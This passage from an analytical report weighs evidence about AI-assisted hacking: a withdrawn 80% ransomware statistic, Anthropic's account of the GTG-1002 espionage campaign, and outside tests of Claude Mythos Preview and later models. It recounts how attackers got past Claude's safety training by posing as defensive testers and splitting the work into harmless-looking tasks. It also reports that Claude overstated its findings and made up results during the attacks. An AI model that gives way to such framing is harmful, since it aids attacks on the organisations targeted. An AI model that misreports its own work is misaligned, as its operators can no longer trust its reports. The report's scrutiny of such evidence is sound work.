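| What it leaves open | Excluded features and attacks nobody tried | Products the researchers did not test | Flaws the auditors missed, including Forshaw's |

Some evidence suggests that open code does more than make audits easier to judge. Švenda's group tested more than 25 hardware wallets, small devices that store cryptocurrency keys, and found almost nothing wrong. Some of the manufacturers had paid for audits, though not for Common Criteria certification. Švenda partly credits good open-source code that manufacturers can copy. But wallets also perform very few functions, which gives researchers less to attack, so comparing them with smart cards doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

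### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Nothing published about ROCA or EUCLEAK shows that a laboratory went easy on Infineon because Infineon was paying. The best evidence on whether such payments distort audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to commission a yearly pollution audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of them and placed about half, chosen at random, under new rules:

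- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their own had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit suspiciously often. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories.

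Factories were assigned to the new rules at random, so the rules almost certainly caused the improvement. But the researchers introduced all the rules together, so the main comparison does not show how much the central payment contributed. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of a re-check could have saved effort by inventing the numbers.

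Security laboratories face a similar temptation, since vendors choose and pay them too. Patel cites security economists who blame this arrangement for weak certificates. Review by a national body gives some protection, but according to Švenda these bodies do no testing of their own. A reviewer reading a laboratory's report may notice that a required test is missing, but is much less likely to notice a flaw the laboratory overlooked.

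The remedy would be harder to apply to security. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney, measure the emissions again and compare the two numbers. If a second laboratory examines a chip and also finds no flaw, both may have missed one. A certification body could instead give laboratories products with planted flaws and count how many they find. That would expose careless work, but it would only test for kinds of flaw the body already knew about. The body could also score laboratories on flaws that outsiders later find in products those laboratories had passed, but for EUCLEAK the score would have come 14 years late.

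Auditors in Gujarat also had a much easier job than security laboratories, which can try hard and still get the wrong answer. The auditors could get the right answer with standard instruments, so most of their false reports were probably dishonest. Central payment would not have let a laboratory test for an attack that nobody had yet invented, and a fixed fee would buy more time only if it were high enough.

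The Gujarat results give good reason to suspect bias when a laboratory has to use its judgement, such as in deciding whether a small timing difference is worth reporting. They give much less reason to think that a laboratory paid by someone else would have found ROCA or EUCLEAK.

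## Two threat reports whose evidence was not published

A skeptic can buy a certified chip and test it, but can't re-run a past cyberattack. Most of the evidence is in private records held by the victim and by companies whose products the victim or the attacker used. The public usually learns about the attack from a *threat report*, in which a company describes what it found.

### What makes a threat report checkable

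Many threat reports list *indicators of compromise*, traces that let others recognise the same attacker. Common ones are the internet addresses the attacker used and fingerprints of the attacker's files. If a report gives an address and a timeline, any network operator can search its own logs for traffic to that address on those dates. A match is good evidence that the attacker's equipment existed and was active at the time, but it doesn't show who was behind the attack or whether they used AI. The lack of a match means little, because the operator may not have been a target.

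A named victim can confirm more than this, since it has its own records of the break-in. Confirmation from a government is harder to judge, because an agency may have watched the attackers itself or may be repeating what a company told it. The summary of GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives two examples of attacks that used AI and credits both to "industry reporting". A reader who took them as official confirmation would count the companies' accounts twice.

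For a statistic about many attacks, readers also need to know which attacks it includes, what counted as using AI, and how AI use was established in each case.

A company can publish useful evidence even when it knows only part of what happened. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on British schools that the security company Bitdefender investigated in 2026. Baciu first separates AI that writes malicious software, AI that helps people write it, and AI that runs the break-in itself. In nine retries, the attacker tried again after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu infers that a person probably chose the tasks and a language model handled the retries.

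Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so Baciu says the company cannot tell which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying commands back and forth. Readers also have the timings and can dispute the inference drawn from them. For example, an attacker who had prepared some alternative commands might have been just as quick.

### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. Two of its four authors were at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two were at Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for measuring cyber risk.

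The paper contains no evidence of AI use in individual attacks. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups. This method could count all of a group's attacks as AI-driven if the group had once used a chatbot to polish a ransom note. The table combines the paper's yearly counts with the sources its footnotes give for the eight groups.

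| Group | Attacks in 2024 | "AI-enabled"? | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | – |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Website predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | – |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
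| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Vendor's account of detecting the group's software |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Vendor's notice of one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Vendor's report calling the group AI-powered |
| **All ten** | **2,811** | **2,272** | |

The ten groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,811, the number that Siegel and colleagues give for all recorded ransomware attacks. That total therefore seems to leave out every other ransomware group. If so, 80.83% is only eight groups' share of the attacks by these ten, and it does not measure how common AI was in ransomware as a whole. The yearly counts also come from a list of the top ten "AI-associated" groups, which includes Play and Medusa. If Siegel and colleagues had counted those two as well, their figure would have been 100%.

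The cited sources also gave little support for the AI labels. The paper cites four advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for groups responsible for 1,707 of the 2,272 supposedly AI-enabled attacks. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the CISA advisories in the paper mentions AI. The source for Akira's 314 attacks in 2024 is a web page whose title is about what the group might do in 2025. Of the eight groups, only FunkSec has a cited source whose title describes the group as already using AI, and FunkSec accounts for less than 3% of the attacks.

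Security researchers began publicly attacking the paper in October 2025. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected to a passage on REvil, a ransomware group that supposedly used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont said that the cited sources did not contain this claim and that REvil had been active before the boom in generative AI. Marcus Hutchins, who tracks ransomware groups professionally, complained that the paper never gave its criteria for deciding that a group used AI. He added that several of the groups had stopped operating before 2023, one of them before the release of the first GPT model.

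Anyone can check those dates. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Hutchins writes that many of the groups did not use AI, but this is harder to check, because it relies on private tracking and criminals may use a chatbot without anyone noticing. The case against the 80% figure doesn't depend on his claim, because Siegel and colleagues were responsible for supplying evidence for their own figure.

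Gooding, who writes for another security vendor, also raises concerns about funding. Companies pay to take part in the MIT programme that published the paper. The paper urges businesses to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which Safe Security sells, and cites the company's marketing. None of this proves that the sponsors influenced the figure, and the arithmetic is wrong regardless of the funding.

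The figure had circulated for more than six months by then. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) assured readers of a trade website that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive data. MIT had taken the paper offline by October 31, the day after Gooding's article appeared. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that a note in its place said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews".

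Siegel confirmed that a revision was under way and restated the paper's main points: criminals are using AI more in ransomware, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies can prepare now. These points may be true, but they are much weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. If researchers still need a way to measure the use of AI, it was premature to give a figure with two decimal places.

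The withdrawal does not show that criminals rarely used AI. Gooding cites a 2025 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which describes AI-written scam emails and cloned voices as real and growing problems. ENISA knew of malware that used AI to carry out parts of an attack, but only from researchers' demonstrations.

A similar figure appeared a year later in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026). In the survey it covers, 84% of ransomware victims said the attackers had exploited AI. This does not confirm the earlier figure, because the survey concerns a later period and relies on what victims believed, and even Bitdefender's investigators could establish little about the AI in the attack they studied. The 84% is also a share of surveyed victims, not of attacks as the headline states.

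### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has much better evidence about attackers who use its own product. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, but does not publish the evidence for this attribution.

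According to Anthropic, the group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's safety training by posing as security staff doing defensive tests and by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the "tactical work". Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. During a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

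Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it does not know what the attackers did with other tools. It also acknowledges that Claude "frequently overstated findings" during the attacks and sometimes made things up. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery.

Other defenders can do very little with this report because it contains no internet addresses, file fingerprints, victims' names or dates for individual break-ins. A company that feared it was one of the 30 could not use it to search its logs for the attackers.

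Anthropic does not say why it left these details out, but there are plausible reasons. Victims may want privacy, the authorities may still be investigating, and attackers could learn how Anthropic caught them. File fingerprints might have been of little use, because the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools that legitimate testers use too. That is a weaker reason for withholding the addresses. Anthropic shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations, so a few outsiders may have received indicators privately. The public does not know what they received or whether it matched the recipients' records.

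The figure of 80 to 90% is the hardest to assess. Anthropic says it comes from the speed of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but does not explain the calculation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people account for about 4 or 5% of the working time, whereas Anthropic puts their share of the whole operation at 10 to 20%. Other stages may have needed more human work, or Anthropic may have measured something other than time.

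Whatever measure Anthropic used, it could not have observed all the human work. The attackers built their own software to coordinate Claude's tasks, and Anthropic believes they later handed their access to other teams. Much of that work presumably happened outside Claude. The estimate may be sound for the steps Anthropic could see, but a reader can't tell how much of the campaign those steps made up.

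Claude's false reports are another difficulty, because if Claude told its operators that it had broken into a system when it had not, its records will make the campaign look more successful than it was. Anthropic says its investigators validated the handful of successes, which suggests that they did not rely on Claude's reports alone, but it does not say how. The investigators also used Claude "extensively" to analyse the investigation's data. This is sensible with so many records, but a reader would want to know how they checked its work.

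These doubts apply much less to the campaign's existence than to the percentage of the work that Claude reportedly did by itself. Inventing the campaign would have been very risky, because Anthropic says it notified victims and authorities, who could have contradicted it. Overstating Claude's share would have been much safer, since only Anthropic could see all of Claude's activity. Anthropic's motives were also mixed. Admitting that spies had misused its product was embarrassing, but the story also advertised how capable the product was, and Anthropic used it to argue that defenders need Claude.

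Later reports about attackers' use of AI make Anthropic's account somewhat more plausible. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that state-linked hackers were adopting AI agents. But attackers in 2026 had better models than GTG-1002 did, and a general warning cannot confirm the number of break-ins in 2025, Claude's share of the work or the link to China. To confirm these details, a victim or an agency would have to compare the account with its own records of the campaign and publish the result.

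### Why only one of the reports failed

Critics could show what was wrong with the ransomware paper because Siegel and colleagues had published the names of the groups, the number of attacks and their sources. Readers can find the problem with the total by checking the arithmetic. Anthropic published nothing comparable, so outsiders could neither confirm nor refute its central claims.

Anthropic had direct records of what the attackers asked Claude to do, while Siegel and colleagues had no evidence about what happened in each attack, or at least published none. The two reports are therefore not equally weak, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for what its records contain.

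Anthropic could have reduced that difficulty without naming victims or helping attackers. It could have given the exact number of break-ins, said how many the victims had confirmed, and explained how it calculated Claude's share of the work. It could also have let an outside investigator read the records and publish a conclusion.

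## Outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anyone with access to an AI model can test it again, which isn't possible with an espionage campaign. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally because it was so good at hacking. About 50 organisations received access. Everyone else had to judge Anthropic's claims from the company's own description, the few flaws that programmers had already repaired, and tests by a British government body.

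### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities and writing *exploits*, programs that use a vulnerability to attack a system. It wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, nearly all without human help, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test set-up lacked some of the browser's defences.

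Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify" and published hash commitments to some of the unpublished reports and exploits. They noted that a commitment does not prove what a file contains, and that the file "could be empty". Until Anthropic publishes the files, the commitments mainly prevent it from changing them without detection.

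The best test case was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found it and written a working exploit "fully autonomously". According to a timeline in a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, FreeBSD had fixed the flaw on March 26 and credited Carlini and Claude. Anyone could therefore confirm that the flaw was real and that Anthropic had reported it.

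The public record could not confirm that Mythos Preview had worked alone, and it gave reason to doubt that the exploit required a new model. Three days after FreeBSD's announcement, an outside group asked Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, to exploit the flaw and had two working exploits after about four hours. Carlini and colleagues reply that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. That difference is important, but only someone with Anthropic's logs could check it.

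### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, was one of the few outside organisations to test Mythos Preview and publish scores. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI covers two kinds of test that it had already run on earlier models.

In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's expert-level challenges typically require at least ten years' experience. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

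These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack involves many steps in sequence. AISI therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

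Mythos Preview's improvement is probably real. If Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were equally good, and three of their 30 runs succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview only 3% of the time. But the size of the improvement is uncertain because ten attempts are few. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The simulated network was also an easy target. AISI placed the model inside the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model never finished a second range, Cooling Tower,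 which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI did not test Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model finds unknown flaws in heavily checked software. Its test ranges contained weaknesses that AISI had put there.

### Why the tests had to stay the same

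A list of discoveries does not show whether another model would have made them. Anthropic found its showcase flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, after about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. An older model might have found the same flaw for the same money, or for ten times as much. Carlini and colleagues wanted new flaws because a model could not have memorised them from its training data. That precaution is sensible, but it makes comparison harder because nobody had set earlier models the same task.

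Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an AI research group's review of the public evidence, shows how a model's ability can be confused with the effort put into using it. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded severe flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview had just arrived, along with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic for using it. Earlier models might also have found many more flaws with that much spending.

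AISI could tell whether a better result came from a better model or from more effort because it gave different models the same tasks and limited how many *tokens* they could use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the number used is a rough measure of effort. If a new model gets further on the same network with the same token limit, extra effort can't be the reason.

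AISI also tests competing companies' models, so it could make a comparison that Anthropic's launch report could not have included. By the end of April, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as good as Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted at the time that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. The Decoder reported that the gap between the two models on AISI's difficult single challenges was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

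Some older models in the series had only five runs at the full allowance of 100 million tokens, and others stopped at 10 million. The Decoder's article also gives Mythos Preview a score of 68.6%, not the 73% that AISI had published earlier in the month. Differences of a few points between models should therefore carry little weight.

A fixed test also stops being useful once models are too good for it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, estimated the length of the tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI kept the token limit at 2.5 million so that results would be comparable, knowing this would understate the models' ability. In February it had calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend, but AISI couldn't tell by how much. Mythos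 Preview had solved the six longest tasks on every attempt.

### Two versions with one name

In AISI's May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had previously finished the Cooling Tower range.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
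| Mythos Preview, tested first | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement.

Epoch AI writes that Anthropic gave its partners the stronger version of Mythos Preview on April 7, and that some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used the weaker one. The claim that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview was therefore true of a version the partners were not using. Anthropic used the same name for both versions, whereas a smart card's certificate identifies the version it covers.

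### Exploits on academic benchmarks

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two new benchmarks led by university researchers. In each, the model must write a working exploit for a known flaw that has already been fixed.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part for 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so for any of them in the same set-up. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws in a wider range of software, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6. ExploitBench tests models against some standard defences that the basic version of ExploitGym switches off.

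Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, so the tests were not fully independent. But outsiders chose the tasks, and a program scored the ExploitBench results. Anthropic also gave the ExploitBench researchers its transcripts, and they verified the results. Selective reporting would have been harder than in April, when Anthropic chose both the tasks and the examples. Some of the flaws may have been in the models' training data, but that would have helped Opus 4.6 too and can hardly explain a tenfold difference.

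Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI said the gain in exploit development was clear but the gain in finding flaws was uncertain.

### AISLE's test with cheap models

AISLE, a start-up in Prague, has its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, its founder, Fort, had published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which tested whether cheap models could recognise the showcased flaws. Fort gave eight models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw. Most were open models, which anyone can download. All eight detected the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Anthropic charged $25 to $125 per million tokens for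 Mythos Preview.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models explained it fully and another explained it partly. A third rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded from results like these that no single model is best at security and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

Fort acknowledges that the models had a lot of help. AISLE gave them the function that contained the flaw, so they did not have to search FreeBSD for it. AISLE also told them which part of the function's input came from the network, and in other tests it hinted at the kind of mistake to consider. Fort describes the results as an upper limit on what these models would achieve in a search without hints.

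Chase Brower, a reader, then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, which AISLE had not done, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Anyone could run this test because the model was open, whereas few people could have repeated a test of Mythos Preview.

AISLE called the objection fair and ran the comparison itself, usually three times per model. The seven models it tested flagged the flawed code in all 20 runs and the repaired code in 13 of 19. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, never flagged the repaired code, but it flagged a harmless piece of code as dangerous in another of AISLE's tests.

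By Bayes' rule, an alarm at those rates multiplies the odds that a function is flawed by only about 1.5. The "eight out of eight" score was less impressive than it sounded because the test contained no safe code, so a program that flagged everything would have scored the same.

### A whole codebase and a single function

Someone searching an operating system for flaws doesn't know which function has one, or whether any does. Because serious flaws are so rare, even a fairly accurate model will raise many more false alarms than it finds real flaws. Discarding the false alarms is the hard part, and AISLE's first test didn't include it.

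Fort replies that a good system narrows the search before the model looks at a function. Anthropic's system does some of this. It has the model rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, assigns copies of the model to different files, lets them run the program to test suspected flaws, and has another copy review the reports. So Fort is right that Anthropic's results do not come from the model alone. But the model ranked the files without being told where the flaw was, while AISLE could select the function because Anthropic had already published the flaw's location.

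AISLE's test therefore does not contradict the claim that Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw by itself, or the claim about exploits. AISLE asked the models how they would exploit the flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but AISLE never ran any of the exploits they described. Fort writes that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable.

The test addresses a narrower claim, that only a model like Mythos Preview could have understood these flaws. This is clearly false for the FreeBSD flaw. Anthropic's technical report did not quite make this claim, though the announcement could leave that impression. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked", and advised companies to start searching with the models already on sale.

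AISLE sells a system that can use anybody's model, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic benefits if they believe the opposite. But AISLE published its full transcripts and its unfavourable results on repaired code, which makes its account easier to trust.

AISLE later offered evidence from searches in which it wasn't told where a flaw was. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE's system searched FreeBSD after the showcase flaw was fixed and found three more vulnerabilities. FreeBSD confirmed them and publicly credited AISLE. In an April release of the encryption library OpenSSL, the developers credited AISLE with finding five flaws and also credited Anthropic with one of them, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

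This is much better evidence than the test on isolated functions, because outsiders confirmed flaws that nobody had known about. It shows that a company can find serious flaws in well-checked software without Mythos Preview, but not that small models can, since Fort does not say which models found these flaws, how many runs they needed, how many false alarms they raised or how much work people did. Counting credits is also a poor way to compare the two companies, because most of Anthropic's findings were still secret and it may have spent little effort on OpenSSL. Fort does not claim that AISLE's system writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview does.

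Reports from people who used Mythos Preview on their own code are mixed. According to Epoch AI's summary, the browser maker Mozilla rated it on par with elite security researchers, and Amazon's cloud division considered it better than earlier models. Both were working with Anthropic. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But earlier tools had already searched curl, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

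| Anthropic's claim | Best outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can attack systems without human help | AISI's cyber ranges | Supported for small, undefended networks, with access provided |
| It writes exploits far better than earlier models | Two academic benchmarks and Epoch AI's review | Well supported, although Anthropic ran its own models |
| It finds unknown flaws in large programs by itself | FreeBSD's confirmation of the showcase flaw | The flaw was real, but only Anthropic could see how much help the model had |
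| It finds flaws far better than earlier models | AISLE's tests and Epoch AI's review | Unclear, because nobody compared models on whole programs with equal budgets |

### Public models in December 2026

April's scores no longer describe the best models. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically at a cost of about $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

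GPT-6.2 Astra is on general sale, but AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The range was better protected than The Last Ones, but AISI still has not shown what these models can do against people trying to stop them.

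Anthropic has widened access to its strongest hacking models, though security professionals still have to apply. Open models have since caught up with the models Anthropic restricted in the spring. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open Chinese model had matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and remove its safeguards.

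## Checking Anthropic's count of software flaws found by AI

In April 2026, outsiders could not count the thousands of severe flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found, because almost all were still unpatched and secret. The following month, the company opened a public coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which reveals few of the flaws but gives enough figures for others to question the total. The numbers below are from the dashboard as of November 2.

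The dashboard covers only Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic wrote in May that its partners in Project Glasswing, most of which search their own products, had found more than ten thousand severe vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot count those. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, points out that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, the flaw never appears on the dashboard.

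### From candidate to repair

A *candidate* is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that one of Anthropic's models has found, before anyone checks it. Anthropic passes some candidates to six security firms it has engaged. The firms try to reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the project's *maintainers*, the programmers who look after the code.

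The May figures in this table come from the dashboard's first version, mostly as reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without the firms' review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
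| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings went out after a firm's review, so the reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones, even though the table looks like a funnel. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers, in many cases because they had asked for everything. These reports had not gone through the check behind the dashboard's best-known figure, and Anthropic warns on the dashboard that they may contain false positives. Thousands of findings that the firms had confirmed were not reported. Some were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest.

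The number of unreviewed reports has also gone down. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 of them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). A month later the dashboard showed 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings, so it stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. Roughly a third of the unreviewed reports therefore seem to have been duplicates or withdrawn. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but maintainers had already received the reports.

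### What the 94.2% covers

The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. Anthropic calls this the "true positive rate", but statisticians call it precision. They normally use "true positive rate" for recall, the share of all existing flaws that were found, which nobody can calculate here because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains.

The firms have reviewed 17% of the candidates (6,376/37,966). If the same share of the other 31,590 were real, they would include almost 30,000 more flaws. That estimate assumes the firms reviewed a random sample, but Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or high in severity. Echo, a software supply-chain company quoted by Help Net Security, made this objection to the May figures, suggesting that the rate may describe only the best candidates. A model could well be right more often about dramatic crashes than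 about subtle suspected flaws, or the reverse, and the published figures don't show which. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every unreviewed one is real.

Anthropic itself made a narrower extrapolation in May. Its model had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and judged 62.4% to be real and of high or critical severity. Applying that percentage to all 6,202, Anthropic concluded that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. This is more defensible than applying 94.2% to all candidates, because it covers only those that the model rated high or critical, but it still assumes that the 1,752 were typical of the rest.

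The firms could answer the question by reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates, one-sixteenth of the number they have already reviewed. The result would very probably be within five percentage points of the true rate.

The firms are outside Anthropic, but Anthropic hires them, decides which findings they see and publishes the totals. Nothing suggests that the firms are lenient. But Anthropic acknowledges that they may wrongly confirm or reject a finding, and the dashboard shows no results from a second team rechecking a sample of their verdicts.

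The definition of "real" is generous too. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that a maintainer won't fix because, for example, an attacker could not normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic says it includes them because the firms give their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report. In a small test, penetration testers assessed 97 severe findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects for free. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Counting the duplicates as correct raises the scanner's accuracy from 88% to 99%.

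### How severe the flaws are

The dashboard also compares the severity ratings that Anthropic's models and the firms gave 1,868 findings. The ratings matched for 88% of them. Agreement was much lower for the 302 findings that the models rated critical. The firms agreed on 170 of these, or 56%, and lowered most of the others one step, to high.

Maintainers seem to disagree with Claude's ratings more than the firms do. Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings that had ratings from both Claude and a maintainer in September. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. These are not the same findings as the firms' 1,868, so the difference doesn't show that the firms were too easily persuaded.

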